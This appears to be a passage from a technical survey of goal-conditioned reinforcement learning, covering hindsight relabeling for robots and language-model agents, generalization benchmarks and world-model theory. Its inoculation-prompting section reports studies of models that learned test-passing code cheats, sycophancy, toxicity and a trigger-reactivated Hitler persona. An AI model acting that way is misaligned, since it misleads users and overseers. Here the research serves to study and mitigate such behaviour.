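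MEGA avoids noisy screens because its builder defines goals only in terms of things like the positions of the blocks, which leaves the screens out. Pitis and colleagues suspect that well-chosen goal spaces were a major reason for its success. They also point out that entropy depends on how the goal space measures things. If a builder records the logarithm of the robot's distance from the start, an even spread of goals puts as many between 1 and 2 metres away as between 8 and 16.

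A drive for coverage gives the agent no reason to avoid doing damage. It can do harm during training because the agent gives extra practice to rare outcomes, and these include accidents. In the block-stacking task, MEGA's performance began to decline after about 5 million steps because it pursued goals off the edge of the table. Pitis and colleagues warn that an unconstrained agent may set itself unsafe goals. Removing dangerous states from the goal list would help, but the agent could still pass through them on the way to permitted goals.

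Bastankhah and colleagues tried a more direct safeguard for single-goal agents. They gave every state in one room of the maze the opposite of the goal's representation, which made the room unattractive to the agent. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found another way to its goal. The results are preliminary, and someone has to identify the dangerous states before the agent finds them.

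## Relabeling goals stated in words

A goal stated in words can leave out details that a goal image has to include, such as where on a shelf a mug should go. It can also set conditions that no photo could show, as in "book a refundable flight under $300".

Relabeling is harder when goals are sentences. When goals are positions, a function φ computes the achieved goal from the state, and when they are entries on a list, the trainer can check every entry. But a run can satisfy many sentences, so no simple formula gives the achieved goal. If a robot drops a roll of tape into a bowl, "pick up the tape", "put the tape in the bowl" and "clear the tape off the table" all describe what it did. The trainer has to choose one description and check that it is true. Recent systems use language models for both steps, which introduces errors that would not occur with a formula.

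### One booking and three new instructions

Suppose a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to click and type, receives the instruction "Book a refundable flight from Boston to Denver on Friday". It finds a suitable flight but buys a non-refundable ticket. A relabeler could attach any of these instructions to the log:

| New instruction | Does it fit the run? | What the agent learns from it |
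|---|---|---|
| "Book a non-refundable flight from Boston to Denver on Friday" | Yes | How to search and book, and which fare "non-refundable" refers to |
| "Book a flight from Boston to Denver on Friday" | Yes, but it omits the fare type | How to search and book, and to buy a non-refundable ticket when the user doesn't mention refunds |
| "Book a Friday flight from Boston to Denver that I can cancel for a refund" | No | To buy a non-refundable ticket for someone who asked for a refundable one |

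The accurate instruction is most useful when the training data also includes successful bookings of refundable tickets, because the agent can then learn which words go with which fare. The instruction alone doesn't show the agent how to find a refundable ticket.

The easiest way to make an instruction fit a failed run is to delete the condition the agent missed. One such vague instruction does little harm, but if the relabeler often deletes conditions, the agent gets hundreds of examples in which the instruction doesn't specify a type of fare and the correct response is to book a non-refundable one. The false instruction is worse, since it presents the original mistake as the correct response.

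An instruction can also fit the outcome but not the way the agent got there. If an agent books the first flight on the page without comparing prices, and that flight happens to be the cheapest, "book the cheapest flight" correctly describes the result. But training an agent to imitate this run under that instruction would teach it to skip the comparison.

### AgentHER

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applied relabeling to the failed runs of language-model agents, which developers usually throw away. The method works as follows:

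1. *Sort the failures.* The system discards runs that contain nothing usable, such as crashes, and runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations. Each remaining run gets a weight between 0.3 and 1.
2. *Extract what happened.* The system lists the facts the agent found and the things it did, using only what the log supports.
3. *Write a new instruction.* GPT-4o mini turns the list into a request that a real user might make, about as complex as the original. It also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
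4. *Check the instruction.* A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new instruction with the full log and gives its own score. The run enters the training data if both scores reach a threshold. Otherwise GPT-4o mini tries again, up to three attempts in all.
5. *Train the agent.* The agent learns to produce the run in response to the new instruction. A second objective makes the run more likely under the new instruction than under the original one.

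That second objective also uses the failed command. In the flight example, it trains the agent to be more likely to buy the non-refundable ticket when asked for "non-refundable" than when asked for "refundable". With the false instruction, it would train the agent to respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing.

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop and a forum, and on ToolBench, which tests the use of online services. For WebArena, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 of the tasks, and Ding kept the other 200 for testing. The system accepted new instructions for 2,144 of the failures. These are the success rates after training two models on different data:

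| Training data | WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena, GPT-4o | ToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B | ToolBench, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 8.2% | 13.7% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% | 18.0% | 54.8% | 61.4% |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 22.3% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Successes plus a memory of useful workflows | 22.4% | 25.6% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% | 29.9% | 72.6% | 75.4% |

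The workflow memory was the strongest competing method. Relabeling all 3,000 WebArena failures cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes. Repeating the process on the trained model's own failures helped less each time, raising the Qwen model's WebArena score from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the gains may differ for today's much stronger agents.

Some of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on accurate instructions. When Ding attached random instructions to the failed runs, the Qwen model still scored 20.4% on WebArena, compared with 17.8% when trained only on successful runs. That 2.6-point difference is about 30% of AgentHER's gain. The failed runs probably still taught the model how to operate the websites.

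### Errors that the judges miss

Three human raters examined a sample of the WebArena instructions and judged 97.1% of those accepted by both models to be valid, compared with 94.1% when GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The figure was 95.6% when Qwen made both judgments, so a different model seems to catch errors that a second judgment from the same model misses. The system also rejected some valid instructions, which made up 12 of the 31 rejections in the sample.

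An error rate of 2.9% means about 62 false instructions among the 2,144. These would do little harm if spread over many kinds of task. But if a travel site's confirmation page didn't show the refund rules, both judges might make the same mistake on every booking, and false examples could outnumber correct ones for instructions with a refund condition.

If no attempt passes both models' checks, the published algorithm can still accept an instruction that GPT-4o mini scored slightly below the threshold, without sending it to the second model. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.4 is enough.

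One of Ding's two published examples appears to contain an error. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agent had to list a user's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, filtered them to 8 with recent updates, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The new instruction asked for all open issues, and both judges accepted it because the log contained all 11. The agent's answer covered only 8, so training on this example teaches it to leave some out. The missing three were presumably the stale issues the user had asked for. A judge therefore has to check the agent's final answer as well as the facts in the log.

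Another way to check a new instruction is to have the agent try it. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, had a model rewrite the task for a failed run and then ran the agent again on the new task. About half of the failures became successes. This tests whether the agent can do the task when asked, which can't be learned from reading an old log. However, it requires another run and a way to grade the result, and it is a bad idea when runs have real consequences, such as buying a plane ticket.

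### Learning from Hindsight

AgentHER relabels runs after collecting them. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel a robot's failures while it is still learning. They train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of its group:

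advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the robot learns nothing.

Learning from Hindsight (LfH) looks for groups of attempts with an average reward below 0.8 and picks one failed attempt at random from each. A vision-language model receives the video of that attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. It must answer "Nothing" unless the gripper visibly touched an object; otherwise it writes one command of fewer than 20 words that describes what the robot did. The whole group gets the same new command because GRPO can't compare rewards for different tasks. In a separate query, the model judges whether each attempt in the group completed the new command. "Yes" earns a reward of 1, "unsure" earns 0.5 and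 "no" earns 0.

Suppose the robot makes eight attempts to put a green container in a bowl, and all of them fail. The new command is "put the tape in the bowl", and the verdicts are two "yes", one "unsure" and five "no". The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are about 1.6, 0.4 and −0.7. The "unsure" attempt has a positive advantage because most of the group did worse. In a group where most attempts succeeded, the same verdict would give a negative advantage.

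The robot chose its actions while following the original command, so LfH also has to correct for the change of command. An exact correction divides each action's probability under the new command by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over every step so far. Over a long run, this product had a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is useless for training. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces a small bias but makes learning much more stable.

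In simulated tasks with familiar scenes but new instructions, LfH took 6 training steps to perform as well as GRPO did after about 30. It also beat a version of GRPO that rewarded partial progress toward the original command. Imitating the relabeled runs worked badly. On one set of tasks, an imitation method reached 1.5% success after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH.

The new commands have to match the behaviour. On a task that required closing a microwave, GRPO never succeeded, while LfH eventually reached 94%. LfH learned from commands such as "pull the microwave door open", which involve some of the same objects and movements as the task. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new commands among the groups and changed nothing else, success fell to 0%. Random instructions were less harmful in AgentHER, probably because its agents also trained on 500 correctly labeled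 successes.

On a physical arm, the initial policy often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. Relabeling those attempts as "pick up the tape" helped the robot learn which object "tape" meant. After 160 attempts at putting the green container in the bowl, LfH succeeded 56% of the time and GRPO 22%. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for part of the difference.

Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" verdict made LfH less effective. Even with all three, the model sometimes described things that hadn't happened. For example, it labeled one video "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". LfH uses the same model to write the command and judge the attempts, and Ding's results suggest that a different judge would catch more of these errors.

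### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Suppose a developer has thousands of booking logs in which the agent ignored requests for refundable tickets. The logs are still useful for teaching an agent to operate the site. With *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds "ignore any request for a refundable fare" to every training instruction and leaves it out when people use the agent. The developer hopes the agent will learn to use the site and will ignore requests for refundable tickets only when told to.

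*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) briefly places HER among methods that train a model to behave differently under different instructions. It notes that those methods need labels for desired and undesired outputs, while inoculation needs only a description of the undesired behaviour. HER and inoculation also both keep the recorded behaviour and change the instruction to fit it, a closer similarity that the paper doesn't discuss. Hindsight relabeling is meant to make the agent repeat the behaviour on request, whereas inoculation is meant to stop the behaviour when it isn't requested.

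Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of bad training data:

- *Cheating on code.* The solutions passed the test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. Adding an instruction to write such code led to more correct solutions and less cheating after training. Two of the four instructions they tried left the model better at coding than before, even though every training example was a cheat.
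- *A misleading pattern.* Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. Describing this pattern in the training instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to it.
- *Flattery.* The user's proposed answer to a maths problem was always right, so the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Most instructions that told the model the user was right reduced this.
- *Abuse.* The model learned from persuasive but toxic replies on Reddit. Asking for a mean reply during training made its later replies less toxic.

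The wording of the instruction matters. In the flattery test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better. The developer has to know what the bad behaviour is to describe it in an instruction. In two of the six models tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

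Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour. The model still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice rather than the coding fault.

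Tan and colleagues suggest that the added prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers a competing explanation, based on new tests of set-ups from both papers. A model may tie what it learns to whatever prompt was present in training, so even an irrelevant prompt can produce part of the effect. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the coding test, unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse than relevant ones.

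Inoculated behaviour can also come back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so without the prompt, but did nearly every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt's wording was very close to it.

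Training a model on its own outputs reduces this problem. In another test by Dubiński and colleagues, the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time when the model was trained on its own outputs and 22% when it was trained on another model's. Similar and opposite prompts no longer had an effect. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

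These failures suggest that the model responds partly to the instruction's form, not just its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up token instead of an ordinary description, and negating the prompt often still triggered the behaviour.

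A related method, like HER, changes the instruction after the model has answered. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then trains the model as though the prompts had permitted it. In the flight example, the agent would be told to buy a refundable ticket and would do so, and the trainer would then change the instruction to the vaguer "any fare will do". The agent learns to buy refundable tickets by default, even when any fare is allowed, so its choice depends less on what the user says.

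## Testing how widely the agent can be redirected

A user can ask an agent for far more than it ever practised, especially in words, but an agent can accept a goal without being able to carry it out. A single success rate says little about how far its skill extends, because new goals can differ from practised ones in several ways. Each needs its own test, shown here for the delivery robot:

| What is new | Procedure | Baseline | Sign of failure |
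|---|---|---|---|
| A goal among practised ones | Withhold scattered desks from training, then command them | Success at neighbouring desks it practised | It stops at a practised desk nearby |
| A goal outside the practised range | Withhold a whole room | A robot that also practised in that room | It stops at the doorway or wanders |
| A longer route | Train on short trips all over the building, then command long ones | The same robot, given waypoints | Success drops sharply as the distance doubles |
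| A combination | Log door-opening and parcel-fetching in separate runs, then command both | Success at each part alone | It finishes one part and stalls |
| An environment | Train on one floor plan, test on others | A robot trained on the new plan | It turns where a door used to be |
| An objective that isn't an end state | Supply a new reward or rule | A robot trained only on that reward | It arrives but breaks the rule on the way |

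The baselines show how much of a failure is due to novelty. If the robot succeeds at each of two parts 90% of the time, and failures on the two parts are independent, it should complete the combination about 81% of the time. A score of 30% would mean it has trouble combining them. None of these tests shows why an agent pursues what it does. Finding that out requires experiments on whether the agent follows its goal input.

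### Goals the agent has not practised

In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) tested agents on withheld goals. To make the test fair, they drew most of the goals from logs that no agent had trained on, rejected goals that the starting state nearly satisfied, and gave every method the same 700 episodes. One agent moved a robot arm's gripper to withheld positions 98% of the time. The withheld logs came from the same kind of activity as the training logs, so this result applies to new goals that lie among practised ones. There is much weaker evidence that agents can reach goals in a region that training never covered, such as the withheld room in Schaul and colleagues' experiment.

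### Longer routes

*Horizon generalization* is the ability to reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, connect it to a property they call planning invariance. Suppose the best route from s to a distant goal g passes through a waypoint w. A planning-invariant policy takes the same action for either destination:

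π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w).

A policy gets this property if it follows a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g). Such a distance is a *quasimetric*. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can be different in each direction, as with a one-way door.

Myers and colleagues prove that if a policy of this kind is optimal for every trip shorter than some length c, it is optimal for trips of any length. A trip shorter than 2c has a waypoint less than c from both ends. The policy takes the optimal action toward that waypoint, and it takes the same action for the final goal, so it handles the longer trip too. Repeating the argument extends the guarantee to 4c, 8c and so on. The proof assumes the policy is optimal for short trips everywhere, so it doesn't show that the policy will work in a room the robot has never entered.

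Real policies succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. With η = 0.8, a robot that always succeeds at 10 metres would succeed 80% of the time at 20 metres, 64% at 40 and 51% at 80. With η = 0.5, its success rate at 80 metres would be about 13%. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for contrastive RL with a quasimetric and about 0.5 for versions that used straight-line distance between learned representations. A four-legged robot trained on goals within 10 metres also completed some longer trips, but no method generalized perfectly.

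Myers and colleagues point out that the sum of a policy's success rates over all distances becomes infinite once η reaches 0.5, but a policy at that threshold would still rarely reach distant goals. A robot commanded to go 64 times its training distance would arrive less than 2% of the time.

Training on distant goals can also hurt performance. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), policies trained by imitation became worse at reaching nearby goals as their relabeled goals moved farther away. An oracle planner supplied ideal waypoints at a fixed distance, so harder trips couldn't explain the decline. It probably happened because a distant goal gives little information about the next action. From one end of a corridor, the first step may be the same for forty different desks. Policies trained on mostly near goals and some distant ones could still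 do well, so distance wasn't the whole explanation.

The longest simulated routes now run to thousands of steps. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) combined a quasimetric with updates that jump several steps along a logged run. The team built a maze 50% larger than any in OGBench, the standard benchmark for learning goals from fixed logs, and tested routes up to 1,000% longer than those in the logs. Their method beat earlier ones on long tasks and enabled a physical robot arm to join separately logged skills into a longer task.

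### Current results on OGBench

OGBench's mazes use three bodies of increasing difficulty. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as a point that moves directly, a four-legged robot with 8 controllable joints and a humanoid with 21. The giant maze is about twice the size of the large one. In other tasks, a robot arm arranges cubes, operates several objects in a scene or solves button puzzles. *HDFlow* (2026) notes that these tasks test whether agents can put actions in sequence and handle new combinations.

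The point agent's success depended heavily on the method. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026), HIQL succeeded 92% of the time in the medium maze, 49% in the large one and 6% in the giant one. Contrastive RL fell from 65% to 26%. A new quasimetric method, ReQRL, scored 94%, 98% and 91%. A point doesn't have to learn to walk, so the older methods failed at finding the way.

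In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) compared 14 methods on five of the hardest tasks, using up to a billion logged steps. The table includes their own method, DCRL, and two strong competitors, SHARSA and TRL. SHARSA picks intermediate goals on the way to the final one, and TRL estimates the value of a long route by splitting it at random points.

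| Task | SHARSA | TRL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 42% | 79% | 93% |
| Puzzle with 4 × 5 buttons | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzle with 4 × 6 buttons | 55% | 51% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 74% | 0% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 64% |

DCRL cuts a logged run in half repeatedly until only single steps remain. It then learns the value of each stretch by multiplying the values of its halves, starting with the shortest. With γ = 0.99, two four-step stretches worth 0.96 each make an eight-step stretch worth 0.92. A route of 1,024 steps takes 10 rounds, whereas ordinary one-step updates must pass information back 1,023 times. Learning the long stretches first lowered success in the humanoid maze from 93% to 18%. A second objective joins pieces of different runs to find shorter routes. Multiplying values assumes that nothing happens by chance, so the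 method doesn't suit environments with unreliable doors or lifts.

Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. The cube tasks are shorter than the humanoid's trip through the giant maze, yet the success rate with eight cubes never exceeded 15%. On a task with several different objects, Bae and colleagues' planner succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the best earlier method they tested.

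Jeon and Lee also used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to complete four subtasks in a row. The logs covered 34 subtasks, without labels for any particular combination. DCRL completed all four subtasks on 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best competitor. DCRL's rate fell to 1% when it worked from camera images. By this measure, agents are much better at joining stretches of a maze than at joining different manipulation skills.

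### Keeping what an action depends on

A policy with a perfect list of waypoints can still fail if its goal input loses information. Many systems compress each goal into a short code that was trained to predict values. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* that such a code can predict values perfectly yet be useless for choosing actions.

Their example is a line of whole numbers on which an agent can step left or right. The value of a goal depends only on its distance from the agent, so a code that records distance alone preserves every value. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right then have the same code, so the policy can't use it to choose the correct direction.

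They call a code Z *action-sufficient* if

I(A;G|S,Z) = 0,

where A is the best action, G the goal and S the state. The expression measures how much more the full goal would reveal about the best action to someone who already knows the state and the code. In the example, if the two goals are equally likely, the missing information is 1 bit. More data or a larger policy network can't recover it.

Hyeon and colleagues tested this on OGBench's cube tasks with an oracle that supplied perfect waypoints. A policy that used value-based codes succeeded much less often than one whose codes were trained along with its actions. The learned values still rose in the right places along an ideal route, so a developer who checked only the value function would have missed the problem. Training the code to predict actions is a simple fix, and it gave the largest gains on the hardest tasks, where the value-based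 codes often failed.

### Changing which details count

OGBench often uses the entire state as the goal, which requires far more than most users want. In one single-cube task, the state contains 28 numbers, including the speed of every joint in the arm. If relabeling uses all of them, putting the cube in the right place counts as a failure unless the arm also ends up in the right pose.

The *goal-set relabeling* of Vélez García and colleagues adds a mask q to each goal, with a 1 for every number that matters and a 0 for every number that doesn't. The run succeeds if

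(1/|q|) · Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where |q| is the number of 1s. Suppose the delivery robot's state lists its coordinates, heading and battery charge. The mask (1,1,0,0) means "be at this spot, facing any way, with any charge". Training attaches varied masks to the same logged outcomes, so one run teaches the agent about many *sets* of acceptable states. The user can then choose a new mask without retraining the agent.

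Across the manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, the average success rate rose from 24.5% with full-state relabeling to 55.0% with goal sets. Agents trained only on the benchmark's own definition of success reached 60.6%, but they can't switch to a different definition. But in a maze with the four-legged robot, the success rate fell from 82% to 54% for one algorithm and from 61% to 30% for another.

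Vélez García and colleagues then tested one trained agent under seven definitions of success:

| What has to match | Full-state relabeling | Goal-set relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
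| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The agent can switch between goals involving the cube and goals involving its own arm. But it did worse than the full-state agent when the cube's position and rotation both had to match. Its success rate was below the roughly 57% expected from its separate scores on position and rotation, so combining the two seems to add difficulty.

These masks can only require a number to match or ignore it, so they can't express goals like "either of these two desks" or "a battery charge above 50%". The tests also counted a run as successful if it met the goal at any moment, even if the arm then moved away, so they didn't measure whether the agent could stay at the goal.

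### Objectives that are not end states

For an agent that reaches goals, the value of a goal is

V(s,g) = E[γ^T],

where T is the number of steps until it first arrives at g. Maximizing an arbitrary reward means maximizing

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)],

where r can assign any number to any action in any state. On a floor of 1,000 squares with four moves, there are 1,000 single-state goals, but a reward function consists of 4,000 numbers that the user can set independently. Goal-reaching covers only a small part of that space. Three ordinary requests fall outside it:

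- *"Stay near the charger."* The reward is 1 at every step within, say, 2 metres of the charger. An agent that arrives and then leaves has reached the goal but earns little reward.
- *"Never enter room B."* The robot must satisfy sₜ ∉ B at every step t. Two runs can finish at the same desk, one through room B and one around it, and no test on the final state can tell them apart.
- *"Trade speed against energy."* The reward for each step is −1 − λe(aₜ), where e is the energy an action uses and λ is its price. Suppose a fast run takes 60 steps and 20 units of energy, and a slow one takes 90 steps and 5 units. Ignoring discounting, the fast run costs less if λ = 1 (80 against 95), but the slow one costs less if λ = 3 (105 against 120). The destination is the same in both cases.

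A developer can express some of these as end states by adding memory to the state. If the state records whether the robot has ever entered room B, then "at the desk, with no visit to room B" is an end state. But the developer has to anticipate the rule before training, and recording energy use still doesn't specify how much delay is worth accepting to save energy. Zhu (2026) accordingly defines a generalist agent's objective in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* as total reward averaged over tasks and environments, and notes that rewards may include time, energy and safety.

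*Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, aim at this larger space. The method learns a family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers z. It also learns to predict how often each policy will later take each action in each state, counting later visits less. This prediction, M, is split into two learned parts:

M(s,a,s′,a′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′,a′) · ρ(s′,a′).

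F describes where the agent is starting from, B describes what it might do later, and ρ is how common that state and action are in the training data. When a user supplies a reward function r, the system averages r(s′,a′)B(s′,a′) over the data to get z. Adding up predicted visits, each multiplied by its reward, then gives

Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z) · z.

The policy for z takes the action with the highest such value. If the prediction is exact, that policy is optimal for the reward, with no further training. To keep the robot near the charger, the user gives every logged state within 2 metres a reward of 1. A goal is the special case where only one state has a reward.

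In practice, different reward functions can produce the same short list of numbers, and states missing from the data can't contribute to z. The agent may also enter room B despite a penalty if a large enough reward outweighs it. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier reported in 2023 that, in simulation and with good exploratory data, the method reached 85% of the performance of agents trained separately for each reward.

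Later systems of this kind are called *behaviour foundation models*. Meta Motivo (2025) added human motion recordings to forward-backward training, and its simulated humanoid can be given a reward function, a target pose or a movement to copy. HILP (2024) places states in a space where distance reflects travel time, and learns a skill for moving in each direction of that space. These are the most direct attempts to build agents that can be redirected to a wide range of goals, though each still learns about a particular body and environment.

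### What a flexible agent has to know

An agent that can serve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, according to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, in which the effects of actions follow fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and chooses without randomness.

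Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal it must satisfy a *regret bound*:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success of the best possible agent).

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best agent would achieve 80% of the time.

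The proof recovers the environment's probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot will push it 10 times. The robot can bet either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. To show its choice, the robot has to start with a left turn for the first bet and a right turn for the second.

An ideal robot takes the second bet when r is 6, because there is about a 65% chance that the door will open more than 6 times. It switches to the first bet when r is 7. An observer who sees the switch can infer, without looking inside the robot's network, that the door opens on between 64% and 73% of pushes. More pushes narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action yields a complete world model.

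For an imperfect agent, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23 when n = 10 and 0.07 when n = 100. An agent given long sequences therefore needs accurate knowledge, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If a door traps the robot on 1% of its visits, the limit at n = 100 is about 0.015, more than the 1% itself, so the agent may not know about the danger at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no world model.

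One experiment tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the regret bound, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and it doesn't cover environments that the agent sees only in part. It also doesn't show how to identify the agent's goal, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the goal and uses it to work out the world model. A world model alone isn't enough to infer an unknown goal, since a robot that seeks desks and one that seeks chargers could use the same knowledge of doors and corridors.

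Redirecting an agent requires both knowledge of its environment and a way to use that knowledge for a new objective. An accurate world model could, in principle, support planning for any well-defined objective, including "never enter room B", but a trained policy may have no input through which a user can state that objective.

### New environments

What an agent learns about one building may not apply to another. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because the agent must know which features cause others, as well as which tend to occur together.

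*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) describes a typical failure. If a robot learned to move a kettle only while the microwave door was closed, opening the door can disrupt the skill because it changes the robot's input, even though the task is the same. In mazes, HILP's skills similarly adapt to the training layout and transfer poorly to others.

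Their remedy gives each skill only the features that affect how its actions work. A four-legged robot then learns to "walk east" the same way wherever the ground responds the same way, regardless of the surrounding walls. To test this, they added randomly generated maze layouts to OGBench and trained on only one. The movement skills transferred better than those of existing methods, but the robot still needed a planner or a second controller to choose which skills to use in the new maze.

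### Which forms of redirection work

It is well established, at least in simulation, that agents can be redirected to new goals that lie among those they practised, and to longer routes in a familiar maze if the logs cover short trips throughout it. Memorized trips would not easily explain a humanoid's 93% success rate in a giant maze. Users can also change which details of an outcome count, but each new definition needs its own test, as the 29% result for a cube's position and rotation shows.

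The evidence that agents can handle new combinations is mixed. They solve button puzzles almost perfectly, but they rarely arrange eight cubes or complete four different manipulation tasks in a row. Movement skills can transfer to new layouts with the help of a planner. Forward-backward methods can serve many reward functions without retraining, but mainly in simulated environments the agent has already explored, and they treat a prohibition as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. No one has yet shown that agents can reliably pursue goals in regions that training never covered.

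## Testing whether the commanded goal governs behaviour

An agent can reach most of the goals it is given and still tend toward an outcome that nobody commanded. Its success rate won't show this, because it doesn't measure where the failed runs ended or whether the command affected the successful ones.

### Two robots that succeed equally often

Suppose two delivery robots each receive 120 commands, 30 for each of four rooms. Both reach the commanded room 108 times, or 90% of the time. Robot 1 spreads its errors evenly:

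| Robot 1 | Reached A | Reached B | Reached C | Reached D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded A | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commanded B | 1 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Commanded C | 1 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| Commanded D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

Robot 2 always obeys "go to A". It obeys the other commands 13 times in 15, and otherwise goes to A:

| Robot 2 | Reached A | Reached B | Reached C | Reached D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
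| Commanded B | 4 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Commanded C | 4 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Commanded D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Skew-Fit's objective, the mutual information I(S;G) = H(S) − H(S|G), can score both robots. Robot 1 ends up in all four rooms equally often, so H(S) is 2 bits. Whatever the command, the remaining uncertainty is

H(S|G) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 3 × (1/30) log₂ (1/30)) ≈ 0.63,

which gives about 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. The same calculation for Robot 2 gives 1.96 − 0.42, or about 1.54 bits. Robot 2 gets the higher score because its errors are more predictable, even though they are the ones that suggest a competing goal.

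The success rate also depends on what users ask for. If 85% of commands were "go to A", Robot 2 would succeed 98% of the time, and a robot that ignored its goal input and always drove to A would succeed 85%. This is why Skew-Fit's guarantee of even practice had to assume that the policy doesn't ignore its goals.

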